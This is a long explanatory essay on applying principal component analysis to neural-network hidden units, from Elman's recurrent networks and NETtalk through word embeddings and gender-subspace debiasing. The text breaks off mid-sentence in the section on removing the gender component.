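# Principal component analysis of hidden units, from Elman's recurrent networks to SVCCA

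## How principal component analysis is applied to hidden units

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical technique for finding the directions along which a set of points in many dimensions spreads out most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, and note that it was practical only for very small datasets until electronic computers became available decades later. Around 1989, researchers in connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple interconnected units, began applying it to the internal activity of networks they had trained. Others later applied it to word embeddings, learned vectors that represent words, and in 2017 it became the first step of SVCCA, a method for comparing whole layers of networks.

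All of this work assumes that a direction matters to the network if the activity varies a lot along it. That inference is sometimes sound, but to tell when, one needs to know what the technique computes and what goes into it.

### Hidden units and distributed representations

These networks have hidden units between their input and output units. Each hidden unit adds up the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by a connection weight, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to give a number between 0 and 1. The experimenter decides what each input and output unit stands for, but not what the hidden units stand for. Their activities depend on the weights, which training adjusts to reduce the error at the output.

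*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that converts spelling into speech sounds. It has 203 input units that encode a window of seven letters, 80 hidden units, and 26 output units that encode the sound of the middle letter. For each position of the window, each hidden unit takes on a value. These 80 values form the activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per hidden unit.

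Interpreting hidden units one at a time works if the network uses what Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation, with one unit for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. NETtalk's code is mostly distributed. A typical input strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could clearly label a few of them, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. They also trained several networks from different random starting weights and found no way to pair up units with the same function, so a catalogue of single units would describe little beyond one training run. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, goes further and allows that the activity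 of a single unit may be "uninterpretable in isolation".

Suppose a network marks a noun as plural by raising unit 1 a little and lowering unit 2 by the same amount, while both units rise and fall together with the noun's position in the sentence. Each unit then mixes number and position, but the difference between them isolates number. The meaningful direction is a diagonal, so examining one unit at a time will not find it. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) uses "distributed" to mean that the dimensions of variation cut across the units in this way, at least to some degree.

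### Clustering, the earlier tool

Before PCA, researchers usually got around the difficulty of interpreting single hidden units by using hierarchical clustering, which compares whole activation patterns. The analyst measures the distance between every pair of activation vectors, joins the closest pair into a group, and keeps joining groups until a single tree holds all the vectors.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg first averaged the hidden activity for each letter-to-sound correspondence, such as the letter "p" sounded as /p/. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each, which they clustered by Euclidean distance. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Three networks trained from different random starts produced the same hierarchies, apart from some details, although their weights were completely different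 and their individual units showed no such agreement. This is fairly strong evidence that the grouping comes from the task and the training method.

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, used the same tool in 1990 on a simple recurrent network (SRN), which receives a copy of its hidden activations as extra input at the next time step. The network read 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, one word at a time, and had to predict the next word. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary was encoded as a string of bits with a different single bit switched on, so the input didn't mark words as nouns or verbs. Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through again, and averaged the activity of the 150 hidden units over all occurrences of each word. The resulting tree split into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they take an object,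 the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that words of one category follow similar words, so their averaged vectors might be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered all of the more than 27,000 individual vectors. This produced the same tree, with no occurrence of any word in another word's branch, so the averaging had not created the tree. Analyzing an untrained network in the same way would have tested more directly how much the learning contributed.

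The 1990 paper used clustering and mentioned PCA only near the end, as a promising approach already under study. By the following year, Elman had two objections to clustering. First, it gives only an indirect picture of the space. A cluster tree shows which patterns lie near each other, but not where they lie or which direction leads from "boy" to "boys". Second, it plays down the network's dynamics. Part of what an SRN learns about grammar is which states can follow which as it processes a sentence, and clustering discards that order.

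### The procedure, step by step

PCA describes the same hidden-unit space using rotated axes. Elman gave the procedure in a note to his 1991 paper, and the steps below follow it with the centring step made explicit.

1. Freeze the weights of the trained network.
2. Run a set of inputs through it. Elman used the training set.
3. Save the activation vector that each input produces.
4. Subtract the average activation vector from every one of them, so that the cloud of points has its centre at zero.
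5. Compute the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each hidden unit and the covariance of each pair.
6. Find the eigenvectors of that matrix and order them by eigenvalue, largest first.
7. Project the activation vectors onto the eigenvectors of interest and plot the result.

In symbols, let there be $n$ inputs and $d$ hidden units. Write $h_k$ for the activation vector of input $k$ and $\bar{h}$ for the average, and let $X$ be the table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns whose $k$-th row is $h_k - \bar{h}$. The covariance matrix is

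$$C = \frac{1}{n} X^{\top} X .$$

Take any direction $v$ of length 1. The variance of the data along it is $v^{\top} C v$. Maximising this quantity while holding the length of $v$ at 1 leads to the eigenvector equation

$$C v_i = \lambda_i v_i ,$$

and the variance along $v_i$ turns out to be the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ itself. So the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest spread. Searching again among the directions perpendicular to it yields the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on until there are as many directions as hidden units. These are the principal components. (Usage varies: Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives the name to the directions, while Jolliffe and Cadima keep it for the projected values.) The coordinate of input $k$ on component $i$ is

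$$z_{ki} = (h_k - \bar{h}) \cdot v_i .$$

The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the hidden units, which makes it natural to state each one as a share. The explained variance of component $i$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d} .$$

Shlens divides by $n$ when computing the covariance matrix, Jolliffe and Cadima divide by $n-1$, and Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, doesn't divide at all. The choice changes the eigenvalues but not the directions of the components or their shares of the variance. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, since $-v_i$ satisfies the equation as well as $v_i$ does, so two programs can produce mirror-image plots of the same network.

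Most software takes a different route, through the singular value decomposition (SVD). Any table of numbers factors as

$$X = U \Sigma V^{\top} ,$$

where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular and of length 1, and $\Sigma$ has non-negative numbers $\sigma_i$, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this into the covariance matrix gives $C = V (\Sigma^{\top} \Sigma / n) V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are therefore the eigenvectors of $C$, and $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / n$. The two routes agree only if the data are centred, a condition that later work on word embeddings did not always meet.

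The SVD also shows that keeping the first $q$ components gives the $q$-dimensional linear approximation with the smallest total squared distance from the original activation vectors. This distance measures error in reconstructing the activations, which is different from error in the network's output.

### A network with two hidden units

A case small enough to do by hand shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and four inputs produce the centred activation vectors $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Each unit has variance $(4+4+1+1)/4 = 2.5$, and their covariance is $(4+4-1-1)/4 = 1.5$, so

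$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Multiplying $C$ by $(1,1)$ gives $(4,4)$, and multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,-1)$. The eigenvalues are thus 4 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. They sum to 5, so the components explain 80% and 20% of the variance. The SVD gives the same eigenvalues, since the singular values are 4 and 2, and their squares divided by four are 4 and 1.

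An analyst following the usual practice would look first at the component that explains 80% of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the total variance as a common, if subjective, cutoff for deciding how many components to keep, and this component exceeds it on its own.

Now suppose an output unit receives input from the two hidden units with weights $(1,-1)$, so that its output is the activity of unit 1 minus that of unit 2. The outputs for the four inputs are 0, 0, 2 and −2, and they depend only on the 20% component. Setting the component along $(1,1)$ to zero for every input would change no output, whereas doing this along $(1,-1)$ would reduce every output to zero. A plot of the 80% component alone would be misleading, because it puts $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ on the same spot even though their outputs differ the most. Clustering would also be misleading here, because $(2,2)$ and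 $(-2,-2)$ are the farthest apart but lead to the same output.

The variance of a component is related to how much the network uses it. In a network with one hidden layer, the error signal reaches the hidden units only through the output weights, so training tends to spread activity along directions that affect the output. This is a fair reason to expect the large components to matter. But the inputs also differ in ways irrelevant to the task, and training does not guarantee that those differences will be removed before the hidden layer.

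### What PCA assumes

Shlens lists the assumptions: the structure of interest is linear, large variance marks what is important, and the components are perpendicular.

PCA is linear, so it fails when the data follow a curve. Shlens gives the example of a passenger on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the angle of the wheel. PCA returns two straight axes and misses the angle. Elman acknowledged this limitation for networks and added that later units may combine the components in non-linear ways, so the plots can give an incomplete picture of the computation. High explained variance doesn't rule out the problem, since two components can account for all of the variance of a circle without isolating the angle. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, argues that this happened in a textbook example, Jolliffe and Cadima's measurements of 88 fossil teeth. Two components account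 for about 95% of the variance there and the plot suggests clusters, but Marchetti finds a ring. The ring is clear only under cosine distance, which compares angles and ignores lengths. Almost any centred cloud spread over a plane will look like a ring when lengths are ignored, so the Ferris wheel is the safer example.

PCA requires perpendicular components as a mathematical convenience. If a network encodes two properties along directions 45 degrees apart, at most one of those directions can be a principal component, and possibly neither is. When two components have equal eigenvalues, the choice of axes within the plane they span is arbitrary.

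Ranking components by variance makes the result depend on the scale of the units and on the choice of inputs. In the two-unit network, multiplying the activity of unit 1 by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves every output unchanged, but the leading component then lies almost along the axis of unit 1 and explains over 99% of the variance. With the original units and weights, the two components swap places if the inputs that produce $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ occur more than four times as often in the text as the other two.

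The procedure uses only the table of activation vectors. It ignores the task and the later weights, and Bullinaria criticizes the method for leaving out those weights. If the two-unit network had output weights of $(1,1)$ instead of $(1,-1)$, its output would depend entirely on the 80% component, but the covariance matrix, the eigenvectors and the plot would not change.

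## Elman's recurrent network and the objections of the 1990s

Elman applied PCA to the activity of hidden units in a 1989 technical report. That same year, Sanger, at the University of Colorado, applied it to the contribution each hidden unit makes to each output. Elman's 1991 paper contains the best-known analysis, which was meant to answer an objection from philosophy.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that connectionist networks lack the means to represent constituent structure, the way words combine into phrases and clauses. "John chases Mary" and "Mary chases John" involve the same three concepts. If a network represents a thought only by which units are active, it can't distinguish the two unless it also represents which concepts go together and in what roles. Elman's conference paper *Structured Representations and Connectionist Models* sums up the view he was contesting,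 that connectionist representations are "unstructured, atomic, and bounded". His clustering results did not answer this objection, because a tree of averaged word vectors can't show how a word's role changes between sentences. "Window" is a noun wherever it appears, but it is the subject of "The window broke" and the object of "The boy broke the window".

### An artificial language with relative clauses

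In the 1991 experiment, Elman trained an SRN with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. He says its vocabulary has 23 items, although the printed grammar lists 24: eight common nouns, two names, twelve verb forms, "who" and the full stop. Verbs agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" require an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" never do. Any common noun can take a relative clause, which can contain another relative clause, so the language includes sentences such as "Boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

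Relative clauses complicate both the other rules. In "Dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" has to agree with "dog", four words back, rather than the nearer "boys". No object follows "feed", because "dog" already fills that role. As in the 1990 experiment, the network must learn all of this from word order alone.

Training ran in four phases. Each used 10,000 sentences, presented five times, and the share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero to 25%, 50% and then 75%. Earlier pilot networks that received the full mixture from the start had failed to learn the task. Elman later studied this failure in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993).

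Elman then froze the weights and tested the network on sentences generated in the same way as those in the last phase. Several words can usually come next, so he compared the network's output with the actual probabilities of each word in context. The mean cosine between the two vectors was 0.852, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The standard deviation was 0.259, so the network did much worse in some contexts than in others.

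He also looked at single predictions. After "boy" the network expected a singular verb or "who", and after "boys" a plural verb or "who". In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", it expected a verb that requires an object after "Mary", since "boys" was still waiting for a role. After "chases" it expected a main verb agreeing with "boys". (The paper has "singular" here, evidently a slip.)

These tests settle part of the question without PCA. The output at each step depends only on the current hidden state. If the network correctly predicts plural verbs after "boys who Mary chases" and singular ones after "boy who Mary chases", the two hidden states must differ, even though the last three words are the same. The activities of the 70 hidden units must therefore carry information about the first noun's number. The tests don't show how that information is encoded. The network could use one direction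 for all nouns or a separate code for each.

Elman's results are weaker evidence of how far the network generalizes. The grammar produces only 440 sentences without a relative clause, so the simple test sentences were very unlikely to be new to the network. Most of the complex ones probably were new, but they followed the same grammar as the training sentences. Elman acknowledged that his tests of generalization were limited, and that he did not know whether the network could handle kinds of noun phrase that were absent from its training.

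### What Elman found in the components

To find out how the network encodes the information, Elman ran PCA on the hidden activations and plotted trajectories, the paths the activation vector follows as the network reads a sentence word by word.

Elman found that the second principal component encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural. The trajectories of "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" differ slightly along this component after the first word and converge after the main verb. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the gap lasts through the relative clause and closes at the main verb. This timing fits the task, because the subject's number no longer matters after the main verb.

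Elman compared verb types by plotting "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" in the plane of components 1 and 3. The positions of the three verbs differ systematically according to whether the verb excludes, allows or requires an object. The same plane separates "boy" as subject from "boy" as object, the kind of role information Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. Component 4 separates nouns from verbs regardless of role.

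Elman plotted the hidden states along components 1 and 11. When he added a relative clause to "boy chases boy", making "boy chases boy who chases boy", the clause traced roughly the same path as the original sentence, but shifted to the left and slightly down. A second relative clause inside the first shifted the path further. Position in this plane thus indicates how deeply the current clause is embedded. The pattern degraded after about three levels. This affected sentences with a clause in the middle, where the network still needs the outer subject, more than those that simply add clauses at the end.

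### How far the plots support the conclusion

Elman chose these components by inspecting the trajectories. With 70 components there are 2,415 planes to plot, and anyone who looks through enough of them will find some attractive patterns by chance. Component 11 is a particular problem for the idea that variance marks importance, because Elman passed over most of the ten components with more variance.

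PCA had no access to grammatical labels, so it could not have fitted its directions to number or depth, which counts in Elman's favor. He also reports that the embedding pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form. But he plotted only a handful, nearly all built from "boy" and "chase", to keep differences between words out of the plots. The plots therefore give little evidence about whether sentences with "girl" or "dog" follow the same paths.

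More importantly, Elman never changed the hidden activity to see whether the predictions would change. He could have stopped the network after "boys who boys chase", moved the activation vector along component 2 to its position for "boy who boys chase", and checked whether the network now expected a singular verb. If it did, that would have been direct evidence that the network uses component 2 for agreement. If it still expected a plural verb, component 2 might only be correlated with the activity the network uses. The behavioral tests show that the network uses number information, and the plots show that number is visible on component 2, but neither establishes that the network uses component 2 to determine number.

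Elman himself gave a reason to distinguish what a plot of the hidden units shows from what the network needs for its task. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the same words can follow in either relative clause, so the network can predict the next word without distinguishing the clauses, yet the plot separates them.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, found the same thing under more controlled conditions. They trained SRNs on letter strings from a finite-state grammar, a small diagram in which each letter moves the string from one node to the next and the current node alone determines what can follow. An ideal solution would need one hidden state per node, and their network with three hidden units came close to this. It accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings, and of 130,000 random strings it accepted only the 260 that were grammatical.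 A cluster analysis grouped its hidden states by node, and within each node by the path taken to reach it.

With 15 hidden units, only two of the grammar's nodes still seemed to have a single cluster each. The states for three others split according to the preceding letter, although that letter made no difference to the correct prediction. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explain that training pushes states that lead to the same prediction together, while each incoming letter also affects the state, whether or not the prediction depends on it. When there are plenty of hidden units, nothing forces the network to remove these effects. This finding came from clustering, but it applies equally to PCA, which will pick up any such effect that varies enough.

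### PCA on contributions

Sanger's contribution analysis includes the output weights, which PCA on activations leaves out. Sanger multiplied each activation by the weight leading to an output unit and by the sign of the correct output, so that a positive contribution always pushes the output toward the right answer. For a small version of NETtalk, he ran PCA on slices of the resulting table, each covering one output unit or one hidden unit.

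In 1993 Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, extended the method to networks in which some connections skip layers, so that the hidden units carry only part of the traffic to the output. For input pattern $i$, sending unit $j$ and output unit $k$, they define the contribution as

$$c_{ijk} = 2\,t_{ki}\,w_{jk}\,a_{ij} ,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the activation of the sending unit, $w_{jk}$ the weight and $t_{ki}$ the target. The targets are $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, so $2t_{ki}$ is just a sign.

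One of their tasks was to decide whether the sum or product of two digits is greater than, less than or equal to a third number. They trained three networks on addition, three on multiplication and three on both. The number of hidden units and the details of the components varied between networks, but the main distinctions recurred. In all three addition networks, the first component separated "greater" from "less" with "equal" in the middle, and the second separated "equal" from the other two. All three networks trained on both operations had three components, which together also separated adding from multiplying. In one of these networks, the components accounted for 30.2%, 21.9% and 20.2% of the variance.

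The agreement across networks is weaker evidence than it appears because the formula puts the correct answer into the data. The two output units had targets of $(+,-)$ for "greater", $(-,+)$ for "less" and $(+,+)$ for "equal". PCA on these signs alone gives the same two components as the addition networks. The first runs from "greater" to "less" with "equal" in the middle, and the second separates "equal" from the other two. Shultz and Elman recognized part of this problem. They noted that a network has no access to the targets while it processes an input, and that there was a case for leaving the sign out.

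In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane left the targets out of the contributions. They also stopped rescaling every contribution to the same variance, a step that had removed the differences between large and small weights. In a network trained on both addition and multiplication, the first component still separated "greater" from "less" (51.1% of the variance) and the second separated multiplication from addition (20.2%), so these two distinctions do not depend on the targets.

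The same paper shows how much the ranking of components depends on such choices. One task was to output a positive value for points in two opposite quadrants of a square and a negative value for the rest. In the same networks, the distinction between positive and negative outputs appeared on the third component when contributions were rescaled and on the first when they were not. A harder task was to tell apart the points of two interlocking spirals. There, the component with the most variance (40.7%) followed the horizontal position of the input. The distinction between the spirals lay mostly on components 2 and 4, which had 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance, and even these two together misplaced 11 of the 97 points on each spiral. Earlier analyses with rescaling had not separated the spirals at all.

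Both papers suggest a test, but neither reports having tried it. If a hidden unit is strongly associated with a component, removing the unit should damage whatever function the component seems to serve.

### Exception words in a reading network

John Bullinaria compared several methods on a single network, first in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994) and then at greater length in a chapter on analyzing internal representations in Browne's *Neural Network Analysis, Architectures and Applications* (1997). The network was a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needed. He wanted the extra units because he was modeling brain damage, and a network with spare units fails gradually. After training, the network correctly pronounced all 2,998 training words, including irregular ones, and 98.8% of 166 made-up words.

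When Bullinaria averaged the activity for each letter-to-sound correspondence, the first two principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. But PCA did badly on individual words, placing many exceptions, such as "give", in the wrong cluster even though the network pronounced them correctly. The first three components explained only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a plot of two or three of them left out more than three quarters of it. A version with 30 hidden units raised the shares to 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%, which helped only slightly.

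Bullinaria got better results by using the output weights as directions. The weights leading to the output unit for a given sound define a direction in hidden-unit space, and a word's position along it, minus the unit's threshold, equals the input to that output unit. Words that the network pronounces correctly therefore fall on the correct side of the border between sounds, and the plots also show how far from it they lie. Exceptions such as "pint" lay close to the border between the long and short sounds of "i", and Bullinaria connected this with the longer time people take to read such words aloud.

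This method solves the problem in the two-unit example, where the larger component had no effect on the output, but it would have been less useful to Elman. Output weights identify what affects the current output, but an SRN must also keep information, such as the number of a subject, that will matter only several words later.

Discriminant analysis, another way to find relevant directions, takes points labeled by group and looks for the direction that best separates the groups. Bullinaria tried it on the long and short "i". With 160 words the separation was essentially perfect, but it was equally perfect when he assigned the words to the two groups at random. When there are fewer points than hidden units, some direction will nearly always separate any two groups. With all 511 training examples, the separation score fell to 0.61 for random groups, compared with 0.98 for the real ones, but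 the direction for the real groups still failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly.

Bullinaria also compared the discriminant direction with the true one, given by the output weights. The angle between them was 113 degrees in the network with 300 hidden units, which is worse than perpendicular, and 24 degrees in the network with 30. He recommends trying random groups to check any direction found with labels. PCA avoids this error because it uses no labels, but an analyst who searches many components for a known distinction can reintroduce a milder form of it.

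### Counting networks

In 1995, Wiles and Elman studied a task in which the path of the hidden state matters more than its position. The network reads some number of a's followed by the same number of b's and has to predict when the b's will end, which requires counting.

Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, describe how a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 can serve as a counter. The counter starts at 0. Each a replaces $z$ with $0.5z + 0.5$, which halves its distance from 1, and each b replaces $z$ with $2z - 1$, which doubles that distance. Three a's take the counter through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and three b's bring it back through 0.75 and 0.5 to 0, because the two rates, 0.5 and 2, cancel out.

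Wiles and Elman's trained network had learned a version of this mechanism, with the counting spread over several hidden units. Researchers establish such a mechanism by finding the network's fixed points, the states that a given input leaves unchanged, and calculating how fast nearby states approach or leave them. These rates are eigenvalues of the network's update rule, whereas PCA uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix.

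Rodriguez and Wiles did this for a harder language, in which a run of a's and b's has to be matched in reverse order by B's and A's. Their networks had five hidden units. About half of the training runs learned to predict the transitions, but none mastered the whole training set, so they describe the best network, which made one error each on 28 of the 68 training strings. It also handled some strings much longer than any it had seen, including nine a's and nine b's with their matching B's and A's. Near the relevant fixed points, the contraction rate for b was the inverse of the expansion rate for B, and the rates for a and A were nearly inverses. The number of a's was preserved as a small difference in the network's state after the last B, though no hidden unit stored it while the network was processing the b's.

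Plots helped Rodriguez and Wiles find the units involved, but a plot of the states alone would show points converging on a fixed point without showing that the rates match, which is what lets the network count. Variance is also a poor guide here. In the one-number counter, the state is 0.998 after nine a's and 0.999 after ten. That difference would contribute almost nothing to a principal component, but after nine b's the same two states have moved to 0 and 0.5.

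## Word embeddings and the gender subspace, 2013 onwards

Elman's networks learned vocabularies of a few dozen words. By 2013, researchers could train simpler networks on billions of words and publish the resulting word embeddings for others to use.

A word embedding is the activation vector of a hidden layer. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) uses the skip-gram network, which takes one word as input and predicts the words near it. As in Elman's 1990 network, each word switches on its own input unit. However, the hidden units apply no S-shaped function to their input, so each one's activity equals the weight on its connection from that input unit, and these weights together form the word's embedding.

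Write $v_w$ for the vector of the input word $w$, and $u_c$ for the weights from the hidden layer to the output unit for word $c$. The network's estimate of the probability that $c$ appears near $w$ is

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)} ,$$

so words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. An SRN produces a different activation vector for "boy" in each sentence, but a skip-gram network always produces the same one. PCA on embeddings can therefore show how words differ from each other, but not how a word's role changes between sentences.

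### Plots and analogies

The best-known plot from the 2013 paper uses PCA to reduce the vectors for countries and their capitals from 1,000 dimensions to two. The countries are on one side and the capitals on the other, and the lines joining each country to its capital are roughly parallel. Mikolov and colleagues present this as a relationship the network learned without explicit information about what a capital is.

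The plot alone is weak evidence for that. In a set of only countries and capitals, the difference between the two groups is likely to be one of the largest sources of variation, so a leading component will probably separate them. Lines that look parallel in two dimensions may also diverge in the other 998.

Analogy tests use all the dimensions. To complete "Germany is to Berlin as France is to...", a program takes the vector for "Berlin", subtracts "Germany", adds "France", and looks for the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. The best 300-dimensional skip-gram networks got 61% of a large set of such questions right. This is much better evidence of a consistent offset, but the program excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, points out that for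 many analogies the nearest word would otherwise be one of those three.

The gap between plot and test is wider in a second paper from the same group, *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever plotted five English number words beside their Spanish equivalents, and did the same for five animals. They ran PCA on each language separately and then "manually rotated" the plots to bring out the similarity. The rotation is fairly harmless, since they were arguing that a linear map connects the two languages, and a linear map can include a rotation. The small number of words is a bigger problem, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, some linear map will carry any five linearly independent vectors exactly onto any other five. A perfect map would therefore exist even between unrelated words.

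Their evidence for the claim is a translation test. They fitted a linear map to the 5,000 most frequent English words and tested it on the next 1,000. The correct Spanish word came first 33% of the time and in the top five 51% of the time, compared with 19% and 30% for a method based on counting which words occur together. With larger training texts, the linear map's figures rose to 53% and 75%.

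### Word frequency in the leading components

The 2013 plots used hand-picked words. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) ran PCA on the entire vocabularies of several embeddings. The vectors in each embedding had a large nonzero mean, which Mu and Viswanath subtracted. A few components then had far more variance than the rest, and the first two largely tracked word frequency.

They then deleted the mean and the leading components, about one for every hundred dimensions. To test the effect, they compared the cosines between word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. They used seven sets of ratings and two embeddings, one made with word2vec (the software that includes skip-gram) and the other with GloVe, a different algorithm. Thirteen of the 14 scores rose. GloVe's score on rare words rose from 46.4 to 52.0, but its score on one other set fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

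The directions of highest variance therefore mostly interfered with judging similarity of meaning. The network may still have needed them for its task of predicting nearby words, but Mu and Viswanath didn't measure whether it did. Researchers working on current language models take similar precautions. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, a 2026 paper on positive and negative emotional tone, removes the first ten principal components of neutral text from the direction it uses to change a model's behavior.

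### PCA on differences between paired words

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied PCA to differences between word vectors instead of to the vectors themselves. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" cancels much of what the two words share, such as being frequent pronouns, and should leave mostly gender.

Bolukbasi et al. (2016) used a public 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News and scaled every vector to length 1. The difference between the vectors of a single pair of words is unreliable because words have several uses ("man" can also be a verb or an exclamation), so they took ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. As a check, they asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition or by stereotype, then guessed each word's gender by which member of a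 pair it was closer to. With she–he, the guess was right for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of those gendered by stereotype.

The first principal component of the ten differences explained most of the variance, far more than the second. They took this direction, $g$, as the gender subspace. Even ten meaningless vectors have a first component, so they repeated the analysis with ten random vectors of length 1, averaging over 1,000 draws. For the random vectors, the explained variance fell gradually from one component to the next.

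This control rules out the small number of vectors as the explanation, but it is lenient because random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Random pairs of real words make a stricter control, since the differences between real words can share directions unrelated to gender, such as word frequency.

### Centring and the shared direction

The phrase "PCA on the differences" hides a choice that can change the answer completely. In their formula, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract from each word the mean of its own pair. For a pair $a_i, b_i$ with difference $d_i = a_i - b_i$, this leaves $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. They average the outer products of these two vectors and add up the results over the $n$ pairs:

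$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_i d_i^{\top}}{4} + \frac{d_i d_i^{\top}}{4}\right] = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top} .$$

The factor of one quarter doesn't affect the eigenvectors. The result is therefore PCA on the differences without subtracting their average $\bar{d}$. Ordinary PCA would subtract it, and the two are related by

$$\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = n\,\bar{d}\,\bar{d}^{\top} + \sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})(d_i - \bar{d})^{\top} .$$

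The first term on the right is what the pairs have in common, and the second is how they differ from one another. Centring the differences removes the first term, which should contain gender.

Take the three differences $(1, 0.1)$, $(1, -0.1)$ and $(1, 0)$. They all point almost exactly along the first axis. Without centring, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

and the first component is $(1,0)$, with 99.3% of the total. The average difference is $(1,0)$, so centring leaves $(0, 0.1)$, $(0, -0.1)$ and $(0,0)$. The first component is now $(0,1)$, with 100% of the variance, and it is perpendicular to the direction the pairs share.

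An analyst can avoid this by giving the software both the half-differences and their negatives. Together they have a mean of zero, so automatic centring doesn't change them. *EasySteer* (2025), a software library for altering the behaviour of language models, offers this version as "Center PCA" and PCA on the raw differences as "Diff PCA". By the algebra above, the two give the same direction unless Diff PCA centres its data.

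*HeadEdit* (2026) encountered this problem when applying PCA to contrasts between activations in language models, including contrasts related to calling an external tool. In a Llama model, centring removed part of a shared contrast that was useful for controlling tool calls, so the method had to add the mean direction back. Another remedy is to skip PCA and average the differences. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the average recovers it exactly. Centred PCA would then have no variance to analyze.

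### The choice of pairs

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, tested how much the result depends on the analyst's starting words. They trained 100-dimensional embeddings on 20 resamples of a collection of 8,888 New York Times articles. The original gender pairs again gave one dominant component. When they shuffled the pairings among the same words, no component dominated, and the words at either end of the first component were less clearly gendered.

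The decomposition above explains why. Shuffling doesn't change $\bar{d}$, which is the average of the female words minus the average of the male words. It only makes the differences vary more from pair to pair, because a pair such as "mother" and "his" differs in grammar as well as gender. A dominant first component thus depends on how carefully the words are matched as well as on how strongly the embedding encodes gender.

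A dominant first component doesn't guarantee that the words were well matched, either. Shuffling the pairs meant to capture social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", increased the variance that the first component explained.

The training text also affects the gender component. In the New York Times embeddings, the words at the male end included "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", alongside "himself" and "his". The articles were from April to June 2016, during the baseball season, when Noah Syndergaard was pitching for the New York Mets.

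### Measuring and removing the gender component

To measure bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues take a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral and compute

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c ,$$

where $c$ sets how strictly to count small associations. With $c = 1$ and 327 occupations, the result was 0.08. They call this a substantial component, but a randomly chosen direction in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any given word, so the figure is less than twice what chance would give.

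A small component can still be meaningful. Projecting the occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he" gave an order that agreed fairly well with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (a rank correlation of 0.51), although this projection used a single word pair rather than the principal component.

Their main method for removing bias has two steps. Neutralizing subtracts from each neutral word its component along $g$ and rescales what is left to length 1:

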